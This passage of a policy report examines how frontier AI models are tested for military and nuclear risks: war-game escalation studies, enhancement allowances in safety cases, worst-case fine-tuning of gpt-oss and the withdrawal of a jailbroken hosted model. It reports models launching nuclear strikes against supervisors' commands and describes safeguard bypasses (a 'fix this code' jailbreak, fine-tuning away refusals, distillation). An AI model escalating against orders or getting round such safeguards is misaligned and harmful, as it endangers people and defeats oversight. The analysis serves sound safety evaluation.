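Another finding in the same report suggests why filters might miss such work. Claude refused when two Iranian surveillance units asked it to profile people directly, but Anthropic conceded that its safeguards "did not refuse many of the surveillance software tooling requests". A military request for a program that gathers ship positions looks much like a shipping company's. Tests of a military safeguard therefore need to include requests for harmless-looking components as well as openly hostile questions. They also need to cover requests to gather scattered public facts, which was the Frontier Model Forum specialists' worry about nuclear sites.

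### War games with language models

Most public evidence on escalation comes from simulated crises. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models play the leaders of invented nations. The models chose actions ranging from trade agreements and messages to cyberattacks and nuclear strikes, and another model generated the consequences. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that peaceful actions were more common than escalation in these simulations, but that all the models showed statistically significant initial escalation, and most took violent or nuclear actions in rare cases.

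A policy brief from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, adds that the most escalatory and unpredictable model was the only one without reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings shape a model's behaviour. This suggests that such training helps, although only one model lacked it. In a later test of 12 newer models, better reasoning did not remove the risk, and models sometimes launched nuclear strikes in violation of their supervisor's commands.

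Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a longer contest between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against a copy of itself, totalling 21 games and 329 turns. The models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On every turn they assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved simultaneously, choosing from 30 options between complete surrender and all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and only the side whose choice was replaced knew.

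Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games, or 20 of the 21. The results for each model were as follows.

| Model | Reached the level for tactical nuclear use | Reached the level for strategic nuclear threats | Ended in all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% (one deliberate choice) |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% (two cases, both through the accident rule) |

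The true number of games with a nuclear strike could be lower than the headline figure of 20. Payne counts every action at or above a certain point on the ladder as tactical use, but threats of strategic strikes rank above tactical strikes. A model that jumped straight to such a threat without firing anything would therefore count. In one game, Claude chose a strategic threat because it stayed "below actual nuclear use".

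The accident rule also makes the most extreme result harder to interpret. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, but both times the simulation had escalated the model's actual choice, which was a final warning in one case and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a forum post, focuses its criticism on this rule. Real crises include accidents, so the rule is a reasonable way to study them, but the escalations it produces are not evidence of what a model would recommend.

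Two of Payne's other findings are harder to dismiss. The models never used any of the eight options for concession or surrender, even when they were losing. GPT-5.2 also behaved very differently when a scenario had a deadline. It reached the tactical level 17 per cent of the time without a deadline and every time with one, and its win rate against the other models rose from zero to 75 per cent. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario.

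### Why the models escalated

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, attribute the behaviour to training texts. They argue that writing on nuclear strategy is full of threats and resolve but has much less about how to accept defeat or end a war. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. Panda and Reddie conclude that such games provide data about language models but very little about how human leaders would behave.

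In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) suspect that AI players escalate because of how the games are designed. Both are analysts at Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. They put AI players in a border dispute between two nuclear powers and let them set their own aims. The players avoided war both before and after one side received new tactical weapons. Nuclear weapons were used only when League and Dawson told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms.

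They ran each version just a few times and say they cannot determine the cause. Their players also wrote their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a menu. That difference cannot explain why the third version turned violent, because players wrote their own moves in all three. Both explanations could be true, since an instruction to win could bring out habits that a model learned from strategic texts.

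League and Dawson's result is less reassuring for a military customer than it looks. Real staffs have orders when they ask for advice, so the version with an explicit objective is the closest of the three to their situation. An assessment that tested a model only without objectives would miss the most important condition.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) measures how much wording affects models' answers. It gave eight models 151 scenarios written by specialists in international relations, varying the country that asked for advice and the description of the threat. It asked each question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of those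 GLM answers recommended threats rather than use. Gemini recommended use most often, in 1.9 per cent of answers, but it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

All five runs of a question produced the same answer for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, and three models chose them more often when the prompt included sentences that stressed a threat to the state's survival and mentioned a nuclear strike. Jensen and colleagues note that advice can properly differ between countries, so this variation is not always an error. Disagreement between identical runs is more troubling. If a model recommends a nuclear option one time in five on a question, a tester who asks once will probably miss it. If ten officers ask the same question separately, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least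 one receives that recommendation.

### From simulated play to real advice

Payne told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026) that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos". He is concerned about models that advise human strategists and shape their discussions. In his games, however, no human could question the model's choice before it took effect. A commander may reject bad advice, or may follow it because it arrives quickly and sounds confident. Neither Payne's study nor the benchmark measures how often each would happen.

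Comparing models with people helps a little. Jensen and colleagues cite a simulated US–China crisis, without nuclear options, in which the models' responses could be more aggressive than those of national-security experts. The simulation compared models and experts as players, so it did not test how a model's advice affects officers' decisions. To test that, researchers would need to have teams of officers handle the same crisis with and without the model, then compare the options the teams considered and the orders they gave. European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) discusses experimental war games as a way to study classified decision-support systems.

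Good performance in such trials would also have limits as evidence. In a set of Napoleonic games that League and Dawson ran, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever the state of the simulated world. A model that repeats history can perform well in a familiar scenario and fail in a new one. Testers have few real nuclear crises to check results against, and no case of a nuclear war between two nuclear powers.

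Some analysts still see value in simulated play. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, argues that models could help leaders explore where escalation tends to run out of control, provided that humans make the decision. For that purpose, a model only has to suggest possibilities for people to examine, not predict what leaders will do. Claiming that a model can do this is much weaker than claiming that its recommendations are safe to follow.

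### The rules that apply instead

Directive 3000.09 is the US defence department's policy on autonomy in weapons. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban autonomous weapons. Some weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. According to OpenAI's contract, the January 2023 version requires rigorous verification, validation and testing before deployment to ensure that systems perform as intended in realistic environments.

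The directive requires stronger evidence than most system cards try to provide, but it is about weapons. Software that summarises intelligence or drafts a plan is not a weapon, so the directive mostly doesn't cover it. Target recommendation is less clear. The directive covers weapons that point out possible targets to an operator, but a separate planning tool that ranks sites on a map may not count as part of any weapon. The known uses of frontier models in the Iran war were largely of this kind.

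According to Jensen and colleagues, the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan have each made some kind of commitment to keep any decision on nuclear use in human hands. The other two nuclear-armed states are Israel and North Korea. These political commitments cover only the final decision, so a model could still interpret the warning data or draft the options that reach the leader. They also set no standard for testing a model in those roles.

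The EU's AI Act excludes AI systems marketed, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. National security remains the responsibility of member states. A general-purpose model sold to the public still has to meet the Act's civilian rules, even if an army also buys it. But a developer could fully meet those rules without producing evidence about a separate military system built on the same model.

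### Secret tests and a public statement

There are good reasons to keep military evaluations secret. Realistic tests use classified intelligence and reveal how an army plans. Publishing a targeting system's blind spots would show an enemy how to hide from it. Results on escalation are also sensitive. League and Dawson write that a state that knows which models its adversary uses, and how they behave, may be better able to predict the adversary's decisions. If an army announced that its planning model became aggressive near deadlines, an opponent could use this in a crisis.

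It also makes sense for the armed forces to evaluate the system separately, because they know the mission, control the surrounding software and can test the people who use it. But they may want the system to succeed, so it is important that the testers do not answer to the unit that bought it, especially under secrecy.

Developers can state that their public tests do not cover military versions of a model without revealing any target, weakness or test result. This statement would stop a legislator or an allied government from assuming that a long system card supports the model's use in war. Where even the existence of a military contract is secret, developers could include the same statement in every assessment, so that its presence would not reveal the contract.

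A developer could use such a statement to shed responsibility. That would be harder if the statement also named, where possible, the body responsible for the missing evaluation, and if the developer still reported evidence about hostile forces using the public version. Hostile forces need no contract to use that version, and their use remains a consequence of the civilian release. For Tern, the invented model, the statement might read: "This assessment covers Tern 3.0 on our public service. It provides no evidence that any version is safe for intelligence analysis, military planning, target recommendation, weapons or nuclear command and control. The defence ministry is responsible for evaluating the version we supply to it, and we make no claim about the result."

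## Changes made to a model after release

The statements suggested for Tern so far cover version 3.0 as its developer supplied it. After a release, people connect a model to new software, give it documents its testers never saw and, if they have its parameters, train it further. Changes that make the model more capable are called downstream enhancements. They can make a safety claim false even if the testers got the original model to perform at its best, so a safety case has to allow for them in advance.

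### Six kinds of change

Who can make each change, and whether the developer can see it, depends on the form of release.

| Change | Hosted access | Open-weight release |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on examples of a task (fine-tuning) | The host, or customers of a training service that the host offers and can inspect | Anyone with the skill and hardware |
| Better prompts and scaffolding | Any user; the host sees the requests and can block some | Any user, unseen |
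| Added tools, such as web search or simulation software | Any user who can write a program that calls the model; the host sees what passes through the model | Any user, even on a computer with no outside connection |
| Specialist or restricted data | Anyone willing to send the data to the host | Anyone who has the data, without showing it to others |
| More computing time, for longer reasoning or more attempts | Any paying user, within limits the host sets | Anyone, within the limits of their hardware |
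| Combination with other models | Any user; each host sees only its own share of the work | Any user, unseen |

Restricted data matters most for state weapons programmes. A weapons laboratory would be reluctant to send secret designs to a company's computers, but if the model's weights are published, the laboratory can use the model with those designs on its own computers.

Some changes also weaken a model's safeguards. With published weights, a user can turn off the filters that came with the model and can train it to stop refusing requests. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, warn that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can also erode safeguards accidentally. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. They add that running and fine-tuning the largest open models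 takes a lot of computing power and expertise, so the risk of misuse comes mainly from well-resourced groups. But if one such group publishes its altered copy, others can download it without repeating the training.

### Repeated attempts

If a model succeeds at a task in 20 per cent of attempts, a user who tries ten times has about an 89 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The user pays only for some extra computing time and doesn't have to change the model.

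Like the earlier figures on filters, this assumes independent attempts. A 20 per cent average could also come from a model that always solves one problem in five and never solves the others, and ten attempts would not improve its score. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) estimated that gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75 per cent of a set of professional-level hacking exercises. A model with an independent 20 per cent chance on every exercise would need seven attempts. Wallace and colleagues thought hundreds of attempts might be practical for a well-resourced attacker who searches published code for flaws, but that needing so many would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

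The user must also recognise which attempt succeeded. If right and wrong answers look alike, a user choosing from ten answers still has a 20 per cent chance of picking a right one. Even a rough check that accepts 80 per cent of right answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones raises that chance to about 50 per cent.

Programmers can check a program by running it. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, describe AlphaCode, a coding system that tried its candidate programs on sample tests before submitting any. A thousandfold increase in attempts improved its performance more than a hundredfold increase in training computation would have. Wallace and colleagues had no such check for biology questions. They asked gpt-oss the same questions repeatedly and took the most common answer, but this did not improve its scores.

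Weapons work is at least as hard for an amateur to check as biology. Nobody can quietly test a warhead design, the correct answers are secret, and a gang that tests its plan for robbing a nuclear site will alert the guards. A state programme has physicists and simulation software, and perhaps records of past tests, so it can discard wrong answers that would mislead an amateur. The same 20 per cent score might therefore support an inability argument about amateurs but give almost no support to one about a state. A developer should record how it assumed each group would check the model's answers.

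### How much cheap enhancements add

Davidson and colleagues reviewed results published up to 2023. To compare gains on different tests, they estimated how much more training computation would have produced the same improvement. If a model with a web browser performs as well as a model without one that was trained with five times the computation, the browser has a "compute-equivalent gain" of five.

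Most of the enhancements studied had a gain above five, and some exceeded 20. Fine-tuning for them typically took less than 1 per cent of the original training computation. In one case, researchers used about 0.1 per cent to teach a small model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. The model then outperformed GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train.

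These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and researchers who invent an enhancement tend to report the tests on which it does well. Many gains were also narrow. A calculator, for example, helps only with arithmetic. Multiplying the gains from several enhancements would probably overstate their combined effect. Models in 2023 also had more to gain, because developers now build many of these techniques in before release. Wallace and colleagues expected further training to improve gpt-oss only in targeted areas, since OpenAI had already trained it extensively to reason and use tools. A developer in 2026 should therefore measure the gains on its own model.

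### OpenAI's worst-case training of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make it as dangerous as a capable attacker could. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI wanted to find out whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to the company's High level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

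Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, the ability to collect training data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. They first trained gpt-oss with rewards for complying with unsafe requests, which reduced its refusal rate on them to nearly zero with little loss of general ability. They then trained one version on biology, with a web browser and specialist datasets, and another on 264 hacking exercises.

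OpenAI compared two altered versions of gpt-oss, one for biology and one for hacking, with o3, a model it offers only through hosted access and had judged to be below High capability. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the biology version beat o3 by one point on one test and scored lower on the rest. On SecureBio's tests, it performed about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, an existing open model, with browsing. The hacking version did not outperform o3 on any test, and neither model could complete the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either area.

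This is an inability argument with a stated allowance, so a reader can see which attackers it covers. The allowance may still be too small. Wallace and colleagues concede that their training data was limited, that the software around the model was simple, and that an attacker might gain more by training the model on the documents OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data. Most of their tests were also harmless stand-ins for dangerous work.

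Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with other open models but did not give those models the same worst-case training. They therefore probably underestimated what an attacker could already do with the other models and overestimated the marginal risk of gpt-oss. But a low marginal risk does not make a release safe. They warn that a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could bring open models to a dangerous level without any single release looking significant. A developer therefore has to compare the altered model with a fixed danger threshold as well as with its competitors.

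OpenAI had filtered gpt-oss's training data for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear content, but Wallace and colleagues did worst-case training and testing only for biology and cybersecurity. Their study therefore provides no evidence on nuclear uses, including those of a version trained for that purpose. A reader who saw "worst-case" in the title could easily assume that nuclear uses had been tested.

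### Filtering the training data

A developer can also try to make enhancement harder by filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without documents related to biological threats. Their strictest filter used a list of keywords and removed about 8 per cent of the documents in the main training set. A milder version used a classifier to check some of the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the training computation.

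O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on biology papers for up to 10,000 steps, using about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with earlier safeguards, and showed no visible loss of unrelated abilities. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text quickly undid a safeguard added after training, but the filtered models still lacked the filtered-out knowledge after the same treatment.

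OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss, roughly halving several biology datasets, but the model did about as well on biology as a comparable OpenAI model trained without that reduction. A model can probably learn much the same from half of a large dataset, so a developer that says it filtered its data should also say how much it removed.

The attacks in *Deep Ignorance* were also cheap, taking about 17 hours on two processors, or around $100 at an assumed $3 per processor-hour. OpenAI assumed an attacker could spend at least 10,000 times as much. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run a short attack can afford a longer one. They think good training data is the bigger obstacle, because the harmless dataset they used, together with its tests, cost more than $200,000 to make. That cost could stop an amateur, but probably not a state weapons programme.

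The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied with a question, for example through a web search. Another safeguard reduced this problem, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together. O'Brien and colleagues note that a model that relies on supplied documents adds little if the user could have found them unaided. This is less reassuring for nuclear sites, where the worry is about combining documents that are harmless on their own.

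Research in 2026 strengthened the case for filtering training data, but only in small models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge. On medical text, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did no better than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the figure was about one-thirtieth. *DETER* (2026) reports that developers can make medical knowledge harder to restore by actively suppressing it during training, and that this reduces general ability less when they also filter documents. Its largest model had about a billion parameters, and it does not claim that the results extend to larger models or to hazardous knowledge. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines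 why defences against malicious fine-tuning weaken as an attacker keeps training.

A developer can therefore cite filtering as a reason to expect an attack to take more resources, up to the amount it tested, but not as a permanent limit on what the model can do.

### Writing the allowance

To justify an allowance like the one in the first section's imaginary safety case, the developer has to list the enhancements it assumes, estimate their effect, leave a margin below the danger threshold and state when the claim expires.

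The list should include who makes each change and with what resources, because assuming that a student with $100 will fine-tune the model is different from assuming that a defence ministry will. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that evaluators need a more systematic and detailed way to describe attackers, especially for open-weight models.

The developer can estimate the effect by testing enhanced versions before release. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends this for biological risks, including tests after adversarial fine-tuning. Suppose Tern's developer plans to let customers fine-tune the model through its service. The developer repeats its enrichment test, which had a danger threshold of 50 per cent, with these results.

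| Version of Tern 3.0 | Correct answers out of 60 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 12 | 20% |
| Fine-tuned on public texts about nuclear engineering | 15 | 25% |
| With web search and the ability to run code | 16 | 27% |
| With both enhancements | 18 | 30% |

The developer should base its claim on the last row, since users can combine enhancements. The version in that row scored 30 per cent, but it might get as many as 43 per cent right on other questions of the same kind. That leaves seven points below the threshold of 50 for enhancements the developer didn't test. The tested ones added ten points, so if new techniques added another ten over the next year, the model could cross the threshold. The developer therefore can't support a one-year claim on this evidence, though it might support a six-month claim if it can defend the assumption that gains arrive steadily.

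Davidson and colleagues call such a margin a "safety buffer". Their example is Anthropic's 2023 policy, under which a model passed a task if it succeeded in 10 per cent of attempts, and reached a threshold once it passed half the tasks. The low pass mark partly allows for users who try many times.

The expiry condition should combine a date with events that the developer can detect. Tern's claim might expire after six months, or earlier if the developer connects the model to specialist simulation software, if a customer's fine-tuned version scores above 35 per cent on the enrichment test, or if someone steals the weights. When the claim expires, the developer has to produce new evidence or restrict the service.

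An expiry date is much less useful for an open-weight release, because copies of the model stay in use after the claim expires. The allowance would have to last for as long as people might want to use the model and cover attackers with large budgets and their own data. Tse and colleagues likewise argue that developers of open-weight models should set more cautious capability triggers than hosts do, because a host's safeguards can reduce the risk.

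### Changes nobody foresaw

Later results can refute a specific estimate of how much a model will improve, but not a general caveat that "future improvements may increase capabilities". No developer can list every future enhancement, and even a generous estimate can be badly wrong. In the GPT-4 Turbo case described earlier, a developer that expected better scaffolding to triple the model's 5 per cent score would have allowed for 15 per cent, but the actual score was 71 per cent. If the developer had stated that allowance, the new result would have refuted it, and everyone could have seen which safety claim to withdraw.

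How much this correction helps depends on what the developer can still do. A developer that hosts its model can remove a tool, tighten a filter or stop offering fine-tuning. One that has published the weights can only warn people and plan the next release differently, so the reply to the objection is much weaker for open models. A developer that cannot justify a margin large enough to cover surprises has a good reason to keep the model hosted.

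A developer that misjudges an enhanced model's nuclear uses may never learn of the mistake. People in weapons laboratories are the most likely to discover that the model helps with weapon design, and they usually can't publish what they find. A state that uses the model for this has a strong reason to keep it secret. The developer should therefore not treat a year without contrary evidence as confirmation of its assessment. It should ask the government laboratory that tested the original model to test the enhanced versions too.

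### Who has to reassess

EU law gives the main duties for a general-purpose model to its "provider", usually the company that puts it on the market. According to the law firm Freshfields, someone who modifies the model also becomes a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission assumes in its guidelines that a change is significant if the modification uses more than one-third of the original training computation. If the modifier cannot estimate the original figure, the threshold for models with systemic risk is one-third of 10²⁵ operations.

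Few modifiers will reach the one-third threshold, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional. None of the fine-tuning in Davidson and colleagues' review would have reached it. The most compute-intensive example used about 10 per cent of the original computation, yet it improved performance on hard mathematics tests more than a 67-fold increase in model size did. The attacks in *Deep Ignorance* used less than 0.1 per cent as many tokens as the original training. Better prompts and added tools may need no training. Slaughter and May, another law firm, calls the one-third rule an "indicative criterion", so a smaller change might count in principle. Companies can use the rule to judge when they are likely to take on legal duties, but it is a poor guide to whether a safety claim still holds.

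Anyone who becomes a provider by modifying a model usually has duties only for the modification. If the model has systemic risk, however, they must meet all the duties for such models and notify the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The original provider may still have duties.

The one-third rule does not apply to the original provider. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that later development by the same company, including fine-tuning, never legally creates a new model. This does not mean that the old test results still hold. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies repeat their risk assessment before a significant update under the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice. A developer with written expiry conditions has already said which updates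 it considers significant.

These rules leave many dangerous changes without a new provider to assess them, so the safety case should say who will assess them. The developer should assess its own updates, new tools on its service and customers' fine-tuning there, because it can inspect and stop all of these. A defence ministry that adds secret data or connects the model to military systems should reassess the result itself, because the developer may not be allowed to see it. Nobody can make an anonymous user of published weights reassess anything, so the developer has to cover that user's changes in its allowance before release or state that it makes no safety claim about them.

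## Forms of distribution and what can be undone

The necessary size of that allowance depends on what the developer can still do after release, which varies by form of distribution.

### What the developer controls under each form

| | Internal use | Vetted partners | Hosted access | Open-weight release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| See misuse | Yes, if it keeps and reads its logs | Usually, unless the partner insists on privacy | Partly, because it has too many users to watch closely | No |
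| Repair a safeguard | Yes | Yes, on copies it controls | Yes, for all users at once | Only in a new version, which nobody has to adopt |
| Cut off a user | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the user may open another account | No |
| Withdraw the model | Yes | Yes, if it or a cooperative host runs the model | Yes, on the same condition | No |
| What withdrawal leaves behind | Anything the model did to outside systems | What partners learned or built | What users learned or built, including other models trained on the answers | Every copy |

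Internal use gives the developer the most control but can still cause harm. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was evaluating them, and switching them off did not undo the break-in.

A developer that releases a model only to vetted partners has few users and knows who they are. Anthropic first gave Mythos 5 to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in June to a short list of partners that the US government had approved. But partners may get a version with fewer filters, so a dishonest or hacked partner could do more harm than an ordinary customer. A partner that used Mythos 5 to find flaws in widely used software would still have its list of flaws after losing access. If the model runs on the partner's own computers, as it might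 on a classified network, the developer may be unable to monitor it or switch it off.

Developers may be unable to withdraw a hosted model on their own, because they often sell access through other companies' clouds. Representatives of OpenAI and Anthropic told a UK House of Commons committee that they would act on convincing evidence from British agencies that a model was dangerous. Both added that their ability to switch it off would depend on who was providing it, according to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*. Tom Duff Gordon, OpenAI's head of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, said the company did not always control models that someone else made available. A safety case that relies on withdrawal should therefore name every host and state how quickly each could withdraw the model.

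The developer also needs records to detect misuse. When it discovers a new way around its filters, it can search the records for earlier uses of the same method. For Fable 5, Anthropic required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could study new ways around the filters. It acknowledged that this policy hurt its relations with customers.

No form of withdrawal recovers what people have already learned. The people behind the Iran-linked account that Anthropic banned could keep their program for compiling targeting handbooks. Users can also copy some of a hosted model's ability by distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Techzine mentions an allegation that the Chinese company Alibaba used tens of thousands of illicit accounts to distill Claude.

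Withdrawing a model is a weaker remedy for help with nuclear weapon design than for help with cyberattacks. A criminal group that uses a model to find new software flaws needs continuing access because defenders keep repairing the old ones, so withdrawal would interrupt its work. Someone designing a nuclear weapon may be stuck on a single problem, and the answer stays useful for decades.

### Theft of the weights

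Someone who steals a hosted model's weights gets nearly everything an open-weight release would provide, and the developer may never learn of the theft. Keeping the model inside the company does not remove this risk, because the weights can be stolen as soon as the model is trained.

In the June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic admitted that a determined state could have a significant chance of reaching the unguarded model. But it did not believe that such states were prioritizing these attempts, or that the risk was higher than for other models on general sale.

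Neither qualification makes the risk low. A state's priorities can change soon after a developer publishes its assessment, and the comparison with other models would be true even if all were easy to steal. Anthropic kept its existing security controls and said it was still developing protections against such states.

The admission appears in a passage about chemical and biological weapons, but it applies more widely, because a state that stole the weights would also get whatever the model can do in nuclear physics, cyberattacks or military planning. A safeguards argument about a hosted model is therefore weak against a capable state in all these fields. The developer would need an inability argument instead, which requires evidence about what the unfiltered model could do for that state's own specialists. No such evidence exists for Tern, and hosting the model doesn't make up for the lack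 of it.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

In June 2026, a widely used hosted model went offline within days of its release. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of blocked capabilities.

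Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower way around the filters. According to Techzine, they presented a security test as a request to repair software, reportedly with the prompt "fix this code". Fable 5 identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The US government learned of the researchers' report.

At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff. The company announced the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that it was removing access for everyone. It later explained that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* reported that an unnamed source had told Fortune the company had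 90 minutes to comply.

The order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that required a licence for any export of the models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds. The first was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia.

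Both grounds were open to challenge. The second ground concerns particular countries, but the order covered foreigners from all countries. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter did not identify the military-intelligence uses that the models made possible. Mayer Brown adds that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software in the cloud is not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the government had exceeded its authority.

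The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to go to named organisations and their foreign employees, in a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The model with fewer safeguards thus returned first, which makes sense if the government cared most about who could use it. On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, which had lasted 18 days, citing a new evaluation of the "diversion risks". Fable 5 returned to users on 1 July.

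Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier to block the Amazon technique. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases but raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extremely strong. Because Anthropic hosts the model, every user who returned on 1 July got the version with the new classifier.

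The withdrawal probably removed little danger. Anthropic tested eight other models, most of them less capable, and all could produce the same demonstration of an attack. One was Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, but others could check it by giving those models the same code. Lutnick's order did not affect copies of Kimi K2.7, and no order could have recalled them.

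The episode is better evidence of how fast a company can withdraw a model than of how fast it can detect misuse. Amazon's researchers found the bypass and officials learned of it within three days. Criminals who found a bypass would have kept quiet, and the developer would have had to find the misuse in its own records. Anthropic also opposed the withdrawal, so its compliance with an order does not show that it would withdraw a profitable model voluntarily.

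Anthropic pointed out that neither companies nor governments have an agreed standard for deciding when a jailbreak is serious enough to act on. It is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, which would score a jailbreak on four criteria:

- how much capability it adds to what existing tools provide
- how many different tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
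- how easily others could find it

On the public facts, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion but probably high on the third and fourth, because it reportedly took three words. The proposal covers cyberattacks, but a developer could set similar conditions for withdrawal in other fields. It should set them before release, when it has less reason to argue that a particular finding is minor.

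Tern's safety case could describe how far its release can be undone as follows: "We run Tern 3.0 on our own computers and on two cloud services. We can disable our copy within an hour, and both cloud companies have agreed to disable theirs within a day. We will withdraw Tern from all three if a tester shows that it gives amateurs serious help with enrichment. Withdrawal will not recover answers or programs that users have saved, and we do not claim that our security would stop a state from stealing the weights."

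### When it pays to wait

A developer that might later want to reverse its decision has a reason to delay an irreversible release, even if it is not especially cautious. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this argument about natural areas in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). If building on an area destroys it permanently, and people may later learn more about its value, building now also gives up the chance to use that knowledge.

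For an AI model, let B be the benefit of release, L the loss if the model proves dangerous, p the chance that it is dangerous, and d the cost of delaying release for a test. Assume for now that the test is perfect. If the developer publishes the weights immediately, it gets the benefit in either case but may also cause the loss:

value of publishing now = B − pL

If it waits, it publishes only a safe model and pays for the delay:

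value of waiting = (1 − p)B − d

Waiting is worth p(L − B) − d more than publishing now, so it is better whenever p(L − B) is greater than d. If B = 10, L = 1,000, p = 0.02 and d = 2, publishing now is worth 10 − 20 = −10, which is worse than never releasing the model. Waiting is worth 9.8 − 2 = 7.8.

The developer could also host the model now and withdraw it if it proves dangerous. If the developer withdraws it after 5 per cent of the loss has occurred, and a withdrawn model is assumed to have brought no benefit, this option is worth 9.8 − 0.02 × 50 = 8.8. Hosting is better than waiting in this example because users of a safe model don't have to wait for the test. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

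| Case | Publish now | Wait for the test | Host now, withdraw if dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | −10 | 7.8 | 8.8 |
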